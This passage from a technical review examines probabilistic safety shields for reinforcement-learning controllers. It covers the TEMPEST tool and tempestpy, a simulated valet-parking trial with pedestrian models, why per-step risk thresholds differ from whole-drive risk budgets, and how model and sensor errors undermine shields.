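| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

The shield raised the average score in every maze, but with three or four ghosts the player still almost never won. Jansen and colleagues explain that a ten-step horizon is too short to keep several ghosts from surrounding the player. By the time a trap comes within that horizon, the player may have no good escape route.

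A complete model of one of these mazes would have about 10⁵⁰ states, mainly because each dot can be present or gone. The dots do not affect whether a ghost catches the player, so Jansen and colleagues left them out, which reduced the model to about 10¹² states. For each decision, they considered only the states the game could reach within 10 steps. Even so, the largest maze took more than 269,000 separate calculations and about five and a half hours on one processor core.

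They also saved time by calculating the risk from each ghost separately and combining the results. If one ghost catches the player with probability 0.1 and another with probability 0.05, the combined risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.145. This is correct only if the ghosts move independently. The shortcut would be unsafe for a parent and child walking hand in hand, because each one's movement depends on the other's.

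In a second test, with warehouse forklifts, Jansen and colleagues shielded only the crossings nearest the exit, where traffic was densest. Shielding eight crossings raised the share of successful training runs from 16% to 71%, and shielding more had very little effect. A shield may therefore not need to cover the whole area if engineers know where the dangerous places are.

The 2021 tests of TEMPEST measured how long the tool took to compute shields, not how well the shields prevented collisions. Pranger and colleagues used a warehouse with several robots, a horizon of 14 steps and a relative threshold of 0.9. As they increased the number of rows of shelves from 2 to 20, with three shelves in each, the model grew 36-fold, from 5,184 to 186,624 states. Pre-shields and post-shields took equally long to compute.

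In the 2021 tests, TEMPEST also computed an optimal shield for traffic lights, in a small fraction of the time an earlier program needed. That shield controlled a junction, and none of the tests involved driving a car. Even the largest warehouse model had about a sixth as many states as Cano Córdoba's model of two cars at a crossing.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* used TEMPEST to study how the risk threshold affects behaviour. A simulated drone had to deliver a package among buildings, with a 5% chance in each cell that the wind would push it off course. The shields looked 20 steps ahead and used thresholds of 0, 0.03 or 0.05. Without a shield, the drone learned the shortest and narrowest route, close to the buildings. With a threshold of 0.03 or 0.05, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly farther from them. With a threshold of 0, it took a long detour and earned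 a lower final reward. The drones allowed a small risk learned faster and earned more than both the unshielded drone and the one allowed no risk.

### The Python library tempestpy

Most researchers train controllers in Python, but users of the original TEMPEST ran it from a command line and had to write their own code to read its tables. In 2026 Pranger and Könighofer released *tempestpy*, a Python library that connects TEMPEST to Gymnasium, a widely used interface between learning algorithms and simulated environments. A user can now compute a shield and add it to a training program in a few lines of code.

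The library uses risks instead of safety values. The risk of an action is the probability of a violation if the car takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible, so it equals 1 minus the safety value. In one example, the user enters the property Pmin=? [ F≤15 "unsafe" ], which denotes the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps. The user also enters a risk limit of 0.05, which corresponds to an absolute threshold of 0.95 on the safety value. The user must also supply a function that converts the simulator's measurements into states of the model, for example by rounding a distance of 13.7 metres to 14.

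Pranger and Könighofer also added *sound* algorithms for stochastic games, which TEMPEST had lacked. A sound algorithm guarantees a result that is correct to within a stated error. Ordinary value iteration may not do so when the property has no horizon, because it needs a rule for when to stop, and that rule can stop it too early. Suppose a car is stuck in a place where it has a 0.001 risk of being hit at every step. The risk over an unlimited time is 1, but value iteration approaches this number very slowly. If the program stops as soon as a round changes the result by less than 0.001, it stops after two rounds and gives a risk of about 0.002. A sound algorithm can avoid this by calculating a lower and an upper bound and stopping only when the two are close together. With a finite horizon, the number of rounds is fixed, so this problem does not arise.

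Both demonstrations in the 2026 paper use properties without a horizon. They take place in small grid worlds, and the learning curves are averages over five runs:

| | Slippery cliff | Patrolling adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Slipping into lava | Being caught by another agent |
| Type of model | MDP, with a 0.1 chance of slipping | Stochastic game |
| Risk limits | 0.01 and 0.001 | 0 |
| With a shield | High reward early in training, few violations | Learned quickly to reach the goal and kept avoiding the adversary |
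| Without a shield | Reasonable reward, but violations continued throughout | Low reward, and the adversary kept catching the agent |

In the cliff world, the unshielded agent learned the task fairly well but kept falling into the lava, so a good average reward was not evidence of safe behaviour. In the other world, the adversary followed a fixed patrol route, but the shield accounted for every move it could have made. The agent therefore did not have to learn to avoid the adversary by trial and error.

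These conditions suit a shield unusually well because the software generated each model from the grid world, so the model matched the world exactly. No such software exists for a street, so engineers have to build the model and estimate its probabilities themselves.

Model size also remains a limit because TEMPEST works with *explicit* models, which list every state individually. If engineers added a pedestrian with 1,000 possible positions to Cano Córdoba's model of two cars, the model would grow to about 1.1 billion states, and the safety values for three actions would take about 28 gigabytes at 8 bytes each. Pranger and Könighofer plan to add *symbolic* methods, which can represent many states together compactly.

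## The TEMPEST shield in simulated valet parking

Cano Córdoba modelled the car and the pedestrians in the FOCETA parking system, used TEMPEST to compute a shield from the model, and tested the shield in the Prescan simulator. According to the thesis, this was the first use of a probabilistic shield in a realistic driving simulation.

The shield checks the commands of the learned controller, which uses the pedals and the steering wheel to follow a planned path. The shield can replace throttle and brake commands, but it never changes the steering.

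### The model of the car

The car model comes from a *digital twin*, a detailed computer simulation of a particular vehicle, here a car called the Simrod. Cano Córdoba could run the twin but not see its equations. Each run started with a chosen speed and pedal position, lasted one time step, and gave the distance covered and the change in speed.

Pedal position is given as a number from −1 to 1. Negative numbers mean braking, positive numbers mean throttle, and the size indicates how far down the pedal is. The model uses seven pedal positions, from −0.75 to 0.75 in steps of 0.25, and eleven speeds, from 0 to 10 metres per second. Each value stands for the range of numbers closest to it, so a brake command of −0.5 covers −0.625 to −0.375. For each of the 77 combinations, Cano Córdoba ran the twin with 100 random pairs of speed and pedal position drawn from the two ranges, for a total of 7,700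 runs.

The results of these runs give the probabilities in the Markov decision process (MDP). Suppose that in 70 of the 100 runs for one combination, the speed falls by one step on the model's scale, and in the other 30 it stays the same after rounding. The model then gives these two outcomes probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. It calculates the distance covered by multiplying the speed by a factor fitted to the same runs.

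These probabilities represent the effects of rounding, not wet ground or worn brakes. The model records only the range that contains the car's speed and pedal position, and different values in that range lead to different results. In the data, change in speed correlated strongly with pedal position, and distance covered with speed. These correlations are good evidence that the simple model resembles the twin, but they do not test how closely the twin resembles a real car.

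The thesis is unclear about how finely the model divides distance and speed. Its formula halves each measurement and rounds the result, which gives steps of 2 metres and 2 metres per second. But the thesis also states that larger multipliers make the grid coarser, which fits steps of half a metre and half a metre per second. The difference matters at parking speeds because, with the coarser steps, a car at the system's limit of 2.8 metres per second would be treated as driving at 2, and its calculated stopping distance would be about half the true distance.

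### The model of the pedestrians

In each time step, a modelled pedestrian's velocity has two random components, one along the car's direction of travel and one across it. Both come from a normal distribution centred on zero, so all directions are equally likely. The standard deviation σ is 1 metre per second for elderly people, 2 for other adults and 3 for children.

The thesis gives the average speed as √2σ, but this is the root-mean-square speed. The average is σ√(π/2), or about 1.3 metres per second for an elderly person, 2.5 for a younger adult and 3.8 for a child. The model's younger adults and children therefore move much faster than normal walking speed, which is about 1.4 metres per second.

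They do not get very far, however, because they have no momentum and choose a new speed and direction at every step. The thesis does not give the length of a time step. If it is half a second, a modelled adult compares with a real person walking in a straight line as follows:

| Time | Modelled adult's distance from the start (root mean square) | Steady walker's distance at 1.4 m/s |
|---|---|---|
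| 0.5 s | 1.4 m | 0.7 m |
| 2 s | 2.8 m | 2.8 m |
| 8 s | 5.7 m | 11.2 m |

Cano Córdoba considers this acceptable because pedestrians are slow. For a car that can stop in less than a second, the first two seconds matter most. Over those two seconds, the model's pedestrians move at least as far as real ones.

The random directions are a bigger problem. A person 1.4 metres from the car's lane who is walking straight toward it will reach it in one second. With half-second steps, the model gives an adult only a 16% chance of having moved that far toward the lane by then, because turning back is as likely in the model as walking on. The shield therefore underestimates the risk from people heading into the car's path and overestimates the risk from people walking away.

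### One shield for each pedestrian

A single model of the car and every pedestrian near it would be far too large. If the car has 100 states and each pedestrian has 400 positions, a model with one pedestrian has 40,000 states, but a model with three has 6.4 billion. Cano Córdoba therefore modelled the car with a single pedestrian and used a separate shield for each pedestrian near the car. Each shield lists the actions that pass TEMPEST's relative threshold for its pedestrian, and the car may take only actions that are on every list.

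Suppose the shield for an adult ahead allows gentle and hard braking, while the shield for a child beside the lane allows only hard braking. If the controller proposes holding the current speed, the car brakes hard.

The lists may have no action in common. For example, one pedestrian might be safe only if the car brakes, and another only if it accelerates out of the way. The thesis does not define what the car does then. Cano Córdoba never encountered this case in the experiments and explains that braking as hard as possible is usually safe at low speed, wherever the pedestrians are.

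Separate shields also allow risks to add up. If three shields each accept an action with a 95% chance of avoiding their own pedestrian, and these chances are independent, the car has only an 86% chance of avoiding all three. The thesis does not give the threshold or the horizon used in the trial, so readers cannot work out how much risk the shields accepted or rebuild them exactly.

### Results from 20 layouts

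For the trial, Cano Córdoba fixed the car's starting point and destination and created 20 layouts with random starting positions and velocities for the pedestrians. The car drove for 20 seconds with only the automatic emergency brake (AEB), only the shield, or both. When both wanted to intervene, the emergency brake had priority. The table gives the average over the layouts and, after the ± sign, the standard deviation:

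| Measure | Only AEB | Both | Only shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time with AEB active | 19 ± 11% | 8 ± 8% | – |
| Brake pedal (0 to 1) | 0.39 ± 0.22 | 0.49 ± 0.26 | 0.29 ± 0.27 |
| Throttle pedal (0 to 1) | 0.51 ± 0.21 | 0.46 ± 0.24 | 0.40 ± 0.18 |
| Acceleration (m/s²) | 0.49 ± 0.21 | 0.44 ± 0.18 | 0.36 ± 0.20 |
| Jerk (m/s³) | 1.00 ± 0.80 | 0.93 ± 0.86 | 0.65 ± 0.65 |
| Distance to pedestrian (m) | 4.20 ± 1.00 | 3.95 ± 0.86 | 4.07 ± 0.96 |
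| Time to collision (s) | 4.2 ± 1.8 | 4.4 ± 1.6 | 4.0 ± 2.0 |
| Distance to destination (m) | 13.2 ± 4.9 | 14.2 ± 4.4 | 12.8 ± 5.2 |

Adding the shield cut the emergency brake's active time from 3.8 to 1.6 seconds per run. With the shield alone, the car had the lowest average jerk and used both pedals least. In an example run, the shield began braking earlier than the emergency brake and slowed the car more gently.

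With both the shield and the emergency brake, the car used the brake more than with either one alone, and on average it was farthest from its destination. Cano Córdoba suggests that the combined system may be too cautious. Engineers who add a shield to a car with an emergency brake therefore need to test the two together, because good results for each one separately do not guarantee good results in combination.

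The pedal figures are hard to interpret. If the car never uses both pedals at once, their averages over a whole run can add up to at most 1. For each system they add up to 0.95, which would mean that one pedal was almost fully down nearly all the time. That is hard to reconcile with an average acceleration of only 0.44 metres per second squared. Perhaps each average covers only the moments when the pedal was in use, in which case the braking figures measure how hard the car braked when braking, rather than its total braking over the run.

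### How strong the evidence is

The trial does not show how well the shield prevents collisions, because the thesis gives no collision counts. The layouts were designed to end in a collision unless a safety system intervened. This suggests that the systems prevented the collisions, but the thesis does not report that they did so every time. Even 20 successes out of 20 would show only that the failure rate was below about 14%, with 95% confidence.

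The average distance to the pedestrian is a poor substitute for a collision count, because a car that stays 5 metres away for most of the run and then passes within 10 centimetres of the pedestrian still has a high average. The smallest distance in each run would be more informative.

The improvement in comfort is also uncertain. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. For jerk, this gives 0.80/√20 ≈ 0.18 with the emergency brake and 0.65/√20 ≈ 0.15 with the shield. If the two sets of runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

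√(0.18² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.23.

The difference of 0.35 is about 1.5 times its standard error, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.8 and includes zero. The ratio is 2.0 for acceleration and 1.3 for the brake pedal. The drop in the emergency brake's active time is about 3.6 times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is also the least surprising result, since the emergency brake is needed less when the shield brakes early.

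A paired analysis could be more precise because the car drove through the same 20 layouts with each system. Cano Córdoba could subtract one system's jerk value from the other's for each layout and average the differences, which would remove the variation between easy and difficult layouts. If the two systems' jerk values had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would fall to about 0.16, and the difference would just reach the usual level of statistical significance. Readers cannot do this calculation because the thesis reports only averages and standard deviations.

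### Why parking is an easy case

At the parking system's top speed, full braking stops the car in about 0.56 metres, so braking is almost always a good response. This probably explains why the separate shields never conflicted completely. On a faster road with another car close behind, braking may protect one person and endanger another. The trial provides no evidence about such cases.

The low speed also makes it easier to brake more comfortably than the emergency brake, which acts late and at full force. A car travelling at 2.8 metres per second can stop within 3.9 metres by braking at 1 metre per second squared. A simple rule to brake gently at about that distance might reduce jerk as much as the shield does. The trial did not include such a rule, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from calculating probabilities and how much from braking earlier.

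The model assumes that the car keeps its current direction, so its predictions are inaccurate when the car turns into a bay. At 2.8 metres per second on a curve with a radius of 6 metres, the car is 0.6 metres to the side of the predicted straight line after one second and 2.4 metres after two. The shield may therefore brake for someone the car would have missed, or fail to brake for someone on the inside of the curve.

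Cano Córdoba points out that steering gently would sometimes avoid a pedestrian more efficiently than braking. A shield that could also change the steering would need a larger model, because the car could then move sideways as well as forward.

### The link to the perception monitor

The published evidence covers the shield and the perception monitor FuzzOD better than the connection between them.

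When the FOCETA partners presented the shield in 2023, they showed an interim result in which the simulator gave it the pedestrians' true positions. This is a sensible first test, because any mistake must come from the shield or its model. But the test leaves out the most likely cause of an accident, a pedestrian the detector has missed. In a later account, Cano Córdoba does not specify whether the pedestrian positions in the 20 layouts came from the detector or the simulator.

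Esen and Liao connected FuzzOD to the TEMPEST shield in their test with animals, but they give no figures. *FuzzRisk* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested a newer version of the monitor in the same simulated parking task. This version compares the objects the detector finds with those found in a depth estimate from the same camera. When the estimated risk rose above 0.5, a "controller shield" slowed the car. In one scenario, this kept the car from hitting a cow that the detector had not been trained to recognise.

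Liao and colleagues report an overall collision avoidance rate of more than 80%. They do not give the number of runs, the collision rate without the monitor, or how often the car slowed down unnecessarily. They also do not describe how the controller shield works or mention TEMPEST, so their result cannot be credited to a shield computed from an MDP.

The two mechanisms need different information. Cano Córdoba's shield uses a pedestrian's position to look up an action, so it has no position to use if the detector misses the pedestrian. The monitor provides a risk level for the whole image, which is enough for a rule such as "slow down above 0.5" but not for deciding whether to brake for a particular person or drive past. Such a rule is closer to the Simplex pattern.

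A warning also helps only if the monitor detects the error. On real street images from the nuScenes collection, the depth-based part of the newer monitor found between 30% and 47% of the objects that the detector had missed, depending on conditions. It did worst in ordinary scenes and at night. Some of the objects it failed to find were probably too far away to matter.

Including the chance of a missed pedestrian in the shield's model could connect the shield more closely to perception. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) work on a possible input for this in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*. For the FOCETA parking system, they use the current light, rain and fog to estimate how likely the detector is to work correctly, and how uncertain that estimate is. They also point out that an earlier safety case for the parking system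 had no quantitative method for judging how far to trust its claims.

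## Per-step risk limits and the risk of a whole drive

TEMPEST's absolute and relative thresholds apply to one action at a time, but passengers and regulators care about the risk of a whole journey. Even if every action meets the threshold, the risks can add up to far more than the threshold allows for a single action.

### A small loss at every step

Let *V*(*s*) be the highest achievable probability of staying safe forever from state *s*. A shield with relative threshold λ allows an action if it keeps this probability at or above λ · *V*(*s*) on average. Each further action can reduce the probability by the same factor, so after *n* actions the shield guarantees only λⁿ · *V*(*s*). With λ = 0.95 and 20 actions, the guarantee falls to 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36 of the original probability.

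Small risks allowed at each step can add up to a large risk over a whole drive. Suppose a car has stopped in a motorway lane, where it has a 5% chance of being hit in each step. It could instead pull onto the hard shoulder, where it would be safe for good. Staying in the lane has a safety value of 0.95, because the calculation assumes that the car will pull over in the next step. Pulling over now has a value of 1. A shield that allows any action with at least 95% of the best value therefore lets the car stay, and it does so again at every later step because nothing has changed. After 20 steps the car has only a 36% chance of having avoided a collision, and a controller that never pulls over will eventually have one. A shield with an absolute threshold of 0.95 would also let the car stay each time.

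Cano Córdoba uses an example with this structure to show that no relative threshold below 1 prevents the problem. With a short horizon, even the lower limit of λⁿ can fail, because the calculation leaves out dangers beyond the horizon.

### Three crossings

Heck and colleagues study the original rule by Jansen and colleagues under the name *δ-shield*. The rule compares risks instead of probabilities of staying safe. With δ = 0.5, it allows actions with up to twice the lowest available risk.

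Their first example amounts to a car that passes three crossings, each with a 10% risk of a crash. Waiting avoids the risk at the first two but not at the third, so the lowest possible risk for the trip is 10%. If the car drives on at the first crossing and waits at the second, its risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%. This is less than twice the minimum, so the δ-shield allows the car to drive on. The same calculation applies at the second crossing, so the shield allows it to drive on there too. A car that never waits has a total risk of 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%, nearly three times the minimum.

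If the limit for the whole trip is 20%, the car can drive on at one of the first two crossings but not at both. The right decision at the second crossing therefore depends on what the car did at the first, which a table with one entry per state does not record. Developers still build shields without this memory because they are easier to compute. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) gives this reason for ignoring the risk a system has already taken.

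### Why no shield can give both guarantees

A worst-case shield guarantees both safety and no interference with safe controllers. Heck and colleagues prove that a shield for a risk limit such as 20% cannot, in general, give both guarantees, even with a complete memory of the drive.

The proof needs only a junction from which the car reaches the left or the right road, each with probability 0.5. On each road, the controller can take a safe action or a risky one, and the risky one always ends in a crash. The limit on crash risk for the whole drive is 50%.

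| Controller's action on the left road | Action on the right road | Crash risk of the whole drive | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0% | Yes |
| Risky | Safe | 50% | Yes |
| Safe | Risky | 50% | Yes |
| Risky | Risky | 100% | No |

Suppose a shield gives both guarantees. It must block the last controller's risky action on at least one road, because otherwise that controller always crashes. Suppose it blocks the action on the left road. When the second controller is on the left road, it has behaved exactly as the last one did and proposes the same risky action. The shield has the same information as before, so it blocks the action again. But the second controller is within the limit, so the shield has interfered with a safe controller. If the shield instead blocks the risky action on the right road, the same argument applies to the third controller.

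The argument extends to every limit above 0% and below 100%. For a limit of 1%, one can place the junction inside a larger model in which the car crashes unavoidably in 0.5% of drives and reaches the junction in another 1%. Acting riskily on one road then brings the total crash risk to exactly 1%, and acting riskily on both exceeds the limit.

The shield doesn't know what the controller would have done on the road the car did not take, and more computing power would not supply that information. The theorem would no longer apply if the shield also ran the controller on the other road. This is easy at a junction with two outcomes, but for a neural network in traffic it would mean checking the network's response to every situation that could have arisen. Shields are attractive largely because they make this kind of check unnecessary.

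### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

Since a shield cannot have both guarantees, Heck and colleagues build some that keep one of them in full and weaken the other. The *optimistic shield* assumes that the controller would have acted as safely as possible wherever the car did not go. It adds up the avoidable risk on the current drive:

incurred risk = Σ Pr(drive up to step *k*) · (risk of the action at step *k* − lowest risk available there).

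The risk of an action is again the risk if the car behaves as safely as possible afterwards. At the three crossings, the lowest risk is 10% and the limit is 20%, so the controller may add 10 percentage points in total. Driving on at the first crossing adds 9 points. Driving on at the second would add another 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 points and take the total above 10, so the shield makes the car wait.

The optimistic shield fails at the junction. The controller may add up to 50 points, and the risky action on the left road adds exactly 0.5 × 100 = 50, so the shield allows it. In another drive, the shield also allows the risky action on the right road, so a controller that chooses the risky action on whichever road it takes always crashes.

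The formula also makes the shield very lenient late in a drive. After five steps with two equally likely outcomes each, the exact course of the drive so far has a probability of 1/32. A certain but avoidable crash would add just 3.1 percentage points of risk, so a shield with a 5% limit would allow it if the controller had taken no earlier risks.

The *pessimistic shield* assumes the most dangerous possible behaviour wherever the car did not go, so the controller must take safe actions before it may take risky ones. At the three crossings, the worst controller has a risk of 27.1%, which must first be brought below 20%. Waiting at the first crossing lowers this worst case to 19%, so the car may drive on at the second. At the junction, this shield allows only the safe action on either road.

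### Shields built from logged drives

At the junction, engineers can improve on the pessimistic shield by deciding in advance to allow the risky action on the left road and never on the right. Every controller then stays within the limit, and allowing any further behaviour would break it. Heck and colleagues call such a shield *saturated*. Allowing the risk only on the right would be just as good, so there is usually no single best shield. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no general algorithm that computes one directly.

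The tool builds the shield step by step from logged behaviour, starting with one that allows only the safest actions. Each log entry consists of a drive up to some moment and the action the controller then proposed. The tool tentatively allows that action after that drive, then calculates the risk of the most dangerous controller that the extended shield would let through. If this risk is within the limit, the tool keeps the entry, and otherwise it discards it. The order of the log therefore matters, because an early entry that allows a useless action may use up the permitted risk and leave none for a more useful action later.

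An *online* version needs no log at the start. It begins with the cautious shield and adds the controller's proposals after each drive, so the controller may use them from the next drive on. Adding a proposal immediately would be unsafe, even if it passes the check. At the junction, a car on the left road would add the left risk, and a car starting from the same shield but arriving on the right road would add the right risk. Each risk is acceptable alone and each extended shield is safe, but a controller that is risky on both roads would crash every time.

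| Shield | Keeps the risk of the whole drive within the limit? | Leaves every safe controller alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | No. The actions on any one drive could come from a safe controller, but the controller as a whole may be unsafe. | Yes |
| Pessimistic | Yes | No. It intervenes only while the actions so far could also come from an unsafe controller. |
| Built from logs or online | Yes | No, but it allows more as it grows, and approaches a saturated shield. |

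### Tests on small models

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on a slippery corridor, two drone delivery tasks and a power management problem. They ran each task with three risk limits and three controllers: one that ignored safety, one trained to prefer safe choices and one that acted at random. A δ-shield that limits the difference between two risks instead of their ratio exceeded the risk limit in 12 of the 36 combinations, and the optimistic shield exceeded it in about half. In the larger drone task, the random controller reached a bad state in 78% of runs with the optimistic shield, although the limit was 20%.

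The table gives the results for the smaller drone task and the controller that ignored safety, which had a 24% risk without a shield. The share of actions a shield left unchanged measures how permissive it was.

| Shield | Risk with a 5% limit | Actions unchanged | Risk with a 20% limit | Actions unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the safest actions | 0% | 20.7% | 0% | 20.7% |
| Pessimistic | 0% | 20.7% | 0% | 20.7% |
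| δ-shield (difference) | 0.1% | 21.1% | 24.0% | Almost all |
| Optimistic | 23.4% | 81.3% | 24.2% | Almost all |
| Built from logs | 5.0% | 25.9% | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| Built online | 4.9% | 25.4% | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Built from logs, without memory | 0% | 20.8% | 5.4% | 23.9% |

The δ-shield was at first almost as strict as the most cautious shield and then had almost no effect. The pessimistic shield gave the controller no extra freedom here and hardly any in the other tests. The shields built from logs used almost exactly the permitted risk, although even they blocked three quarters of the actions at the 5% limit.

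Memory did not always help. With the random controller in the same task and a 20% limit, the shield with memory, built from logs, left 72.2% of actions unchanged, no more than the most cautious shield, while the version without memory left 81.2%. A random controller rarely repeats the same drive, so what the tool learns about one exact drive is seldom useful again. The version without memory applies each permission whenever the car returns to the same state.

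The computing demands were moderate. In most tests, 40,000 construction steps brought the shields close to their final permissiveness. The shields needed less than 500 megabytes of extra memory, and even the slowest handled about 700 queries a second. But the test runs lasted only 50 steps. If a step is half a second, that is 25 seconds of driving, and an hour would take 7,200 steps. With runs of 200 steps, the online shield slowed to about 300 queries a second in the smaller drone task. The test models were also small, with at most 87,000 states.

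### From an hourly target to a limit for each step

Suppose a manufacturer wants its car to cause no more deaths per mile than the American average of 1.10 per 100 million miles. At 25 miles per hour, this is a risk of about 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The simplest way to enforce this limit is to divide it equally among the steps. With 7,200 steps an hour, each may carry a risk of up to 3.8 × 10⁻¹¹, or about one in 26 billion.

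*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses this division for runs of a fixed length. Its shield allows the controller's action only if the risk would stay below that step's share if a backup controller took over after that action. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the whole run then stays within its limit, provided the starting state is safe enough and the shield can calculate the risks correctly. In TEMPEST's terms, this is an absolute threshold extremely close to 1, with a horizon covering the rest of the drive.

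Such a shield needs no memory of past risks, but it is very strict. Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, show that over a long mission, equal step limits come close to forbidding all risk. One reason is that the sum treats every step as a separate danger, so if the same pedestrian is a danger for ten steps in a row, it may count much the same risk ten times. A car also cannot save its unused shares from an empty road for a busy junction later.

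### A budget that the car carries with it

A more flexible shield keeps a running budget. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025), every state carries a number *q*, the highest risk the car may still take from there. For each action, the controller also divides the budget among the possible next states, so that

Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *q*(*s*′) ≤ *q*(*s*).

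Each possible next state must receive a risk budget at least as large as the lowest risk achievable from it, so a crash state always receives 1. If the model is correct, the risk of the whole run never exceeds the starting budget.

The shield has to remember only the current value of *q*. At the three crossings, the car starts with *q* = 0.2. If it drives on at the first, the possible crash uses 0.1 × 1 of the budget, and the car reaches the second crossing with at most (0.2 − 0.1)/0.9 ≈ 0.11. Driving on there requires 0.19, so the car has to wait. If it waits at the first crossing instead, it keeps 0.2 and may drive on at the second.

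At the junction, the controller can assign a budget of 1 to the left road and 0 to the right before the car reaches either. This supplies the missing information that the impossibility proof relies on. But the controller then has to divide the budget at every step, which an ordinary trajectory planner does not do. Engineers could use a fixed rule to divide it instead, but the theorem implies that the shield would then block some safe controllers.

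Both methods need a model. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) extends the budget to cases without a model by learning to estimate future harm. Its limit applies to the average harm over many runs, and during training that average can exceed the limit by an amount that depends on the error of the estimate.

In a car, the remaining budget would have to be saved across software restarts, or each restart would give the car a fresh allowance. If the car had a separate shield for each pedestrian, as in the parking trial, all the shields would have to share one budget. Engineers would also have to choose the period the budget covers. A budget per journey gives a two-minute trip the same allowance as a two-hour one. A budget per hour avoids this, but engineers would have to decide whether the car may carry over any unused allowance.

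Carrying over unused risk budget could permit a large risk at the end of a quiet drive. Even without carry-over, a limit on the whole drive can permit a situation in which a crash is certain, provided the situation is rare enough, as on the left road of the junction. Wang and Gros point out that the probability of finishing safely stays at its target only on average, and can fall well below it during an unlucky drive. Engineers would therefore do well to keep a limit on each action alongside the budget, so that no single step can use up much of the budget while a safer action is available.

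## When the model, the sensors or the controller change

A shield makes decisions safe only "within the assumed model", as Heck and colleagues put it, and only if it correctly identifies the car's state in that model. Both conditions can fail on the road. Developers also keep retraining the controller, which changes how often a failure matters. A model detailed enough to be accurate may be too large for any computer to solve.

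### Behaviour outside the model

Suppose engineers compute a shield for dry concrete and the car then brakes on a wet ramp. After one step, the car is going faster than the model allows. If the lookup table has an entry for the new state, the shield keeps using safety values that are too high. If the calculation treated the state as unreachable, the table may have no useful entry. Cano Córdoba acknowledges that the worst-case shields in the thesis have undefined behaviour in such situations. Engineers can at least add a default action, such as full braking, which serves as a Simplex backup without a guarantee, and record every use of it.

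Small errors in the probabilities are harder to notice. Let ε be the largest error in any action's outcome probabilities, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences between the model and reality. Over *k* steps, the true safety value can then differ from the calculated one by up to

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

With an error of 0.01 and a horizon of 14 steps, the calculated value can be off by up to 0.13, so an action with a calculated value of 0.95 might really have only 0.82. The difference is usually smaller, because many of the wrong probabilities are for states far from any danger.

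The standard remedy is a conservative model, like the one used for the CARLA tests. Cano Córdoba calls this an imperfect solution because engineers must retune the model for each application. The model also covers only the errors they anticipated.

### Updating the model from experience

Engineers can instead update the shield using the outcomes observed during training. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* starts with a list of the possible outcomes of each action but no probabilities. While the controller trains, a program counts the outcomes and calculates a range for each probability. A *robust* shield uses the least favourable values in the ranges, and an *optimistic* shield uses the most favourable. The program recalculates the shield after every 1,000 training runs. The ranges shrink as data accumulate, so a robust shield gradually allows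 more actions.

The experiments covered five small simulated tasks, none of them driving, with 100 repetitions of each. In most tasks, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as a shield computed from the true probabilities. In one task, the controller had to choose between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a risk at every step. Without a shield, 40.1% of the trained controller's runs were unsafe, and its average reward was 9.6. With an adaptive shield, no runs were unsafe, and the average reward was 5.1.

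In another task, the controller had to visit checkpoints close to a gravity well without falling in. The unshielded controller became unsafe in 99.2% of runs. A shield with the true probabilities reduced this to 4.5%, with a reward of 19.9. A robust adaptive shield prevented every violation, but the reward was −2.6, so the controller stayed safe by largely abandoning the task.

Robust shields did not always produce the safest controllers either. In an aircraft task, the controller found a mediocre route early and collected most of its data there. The other routes then looked riskier only because their ranges were wider, so the shield kept the controller on the mediocre route.

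To counter this, the training program chose a random action in 5% of steps, even when the shield would have blocked it. This is acceptable in a simulator but not on a street. A car can learn some probabilities without taking such risks, for example by counting how often pedestrians step out in front of other cars. However, it cannot use this method to learn how pedestrians would react to a manoeuvre it never tries.

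Counting also cannot add a missing outcome to the list. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with that case. Its specifications state what the system guarantees if its environment meets certain assumptions. A monitor checks the assumptions at every step. If a pedestrian runs faster than assumed, a program weakens the assumption, or if necessary the guarantee, and computes a new shield.

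The old guarantee may already have failed by the time the monitor detects the violation, so the car needs a fallback until the new shield is ready. Producing the new shield can take minutes, and the car would have to stand still during that time. The developer would also have to assure every shield that the repair program might produce, rather than one finished table.

### False information about the surroundings

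A shield that uses the same object list as the controller cannot correct for a pedestrian missing from that list, because the shield looks up the entry for an empty lane.

Someone can also cause such an error on purpose, by sending false signals to a sensor or placing misleading patterns in its view. An attack may hide a real object or create a false one. If it creates a false one, the shield itself causes the harm by braking hard in moving traffic. Error rates from normal driving are a poor guide to errors under attack, because an attacker can strike where and when the system is weakest.

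The usual remedy is to give the enforcer its own sensor, preferably one that works on a different physical principle. An attacker then has to deceive both sensors consistently. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, describe separate sensors as good practice. Their braking monitor uses a lidar that the driving network does not use. It groups the measured points into objects and calculates each object's speed from two successive measurements, without machine learning.

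Such a monitor is easier to assure than a neural network, but it has less information. Simple lidar processing cannot distinguish children from adults, so the parking shield would have to treat everyone as a child, the fastest kind of pedestrian in its model.

### Shields for uncertain states

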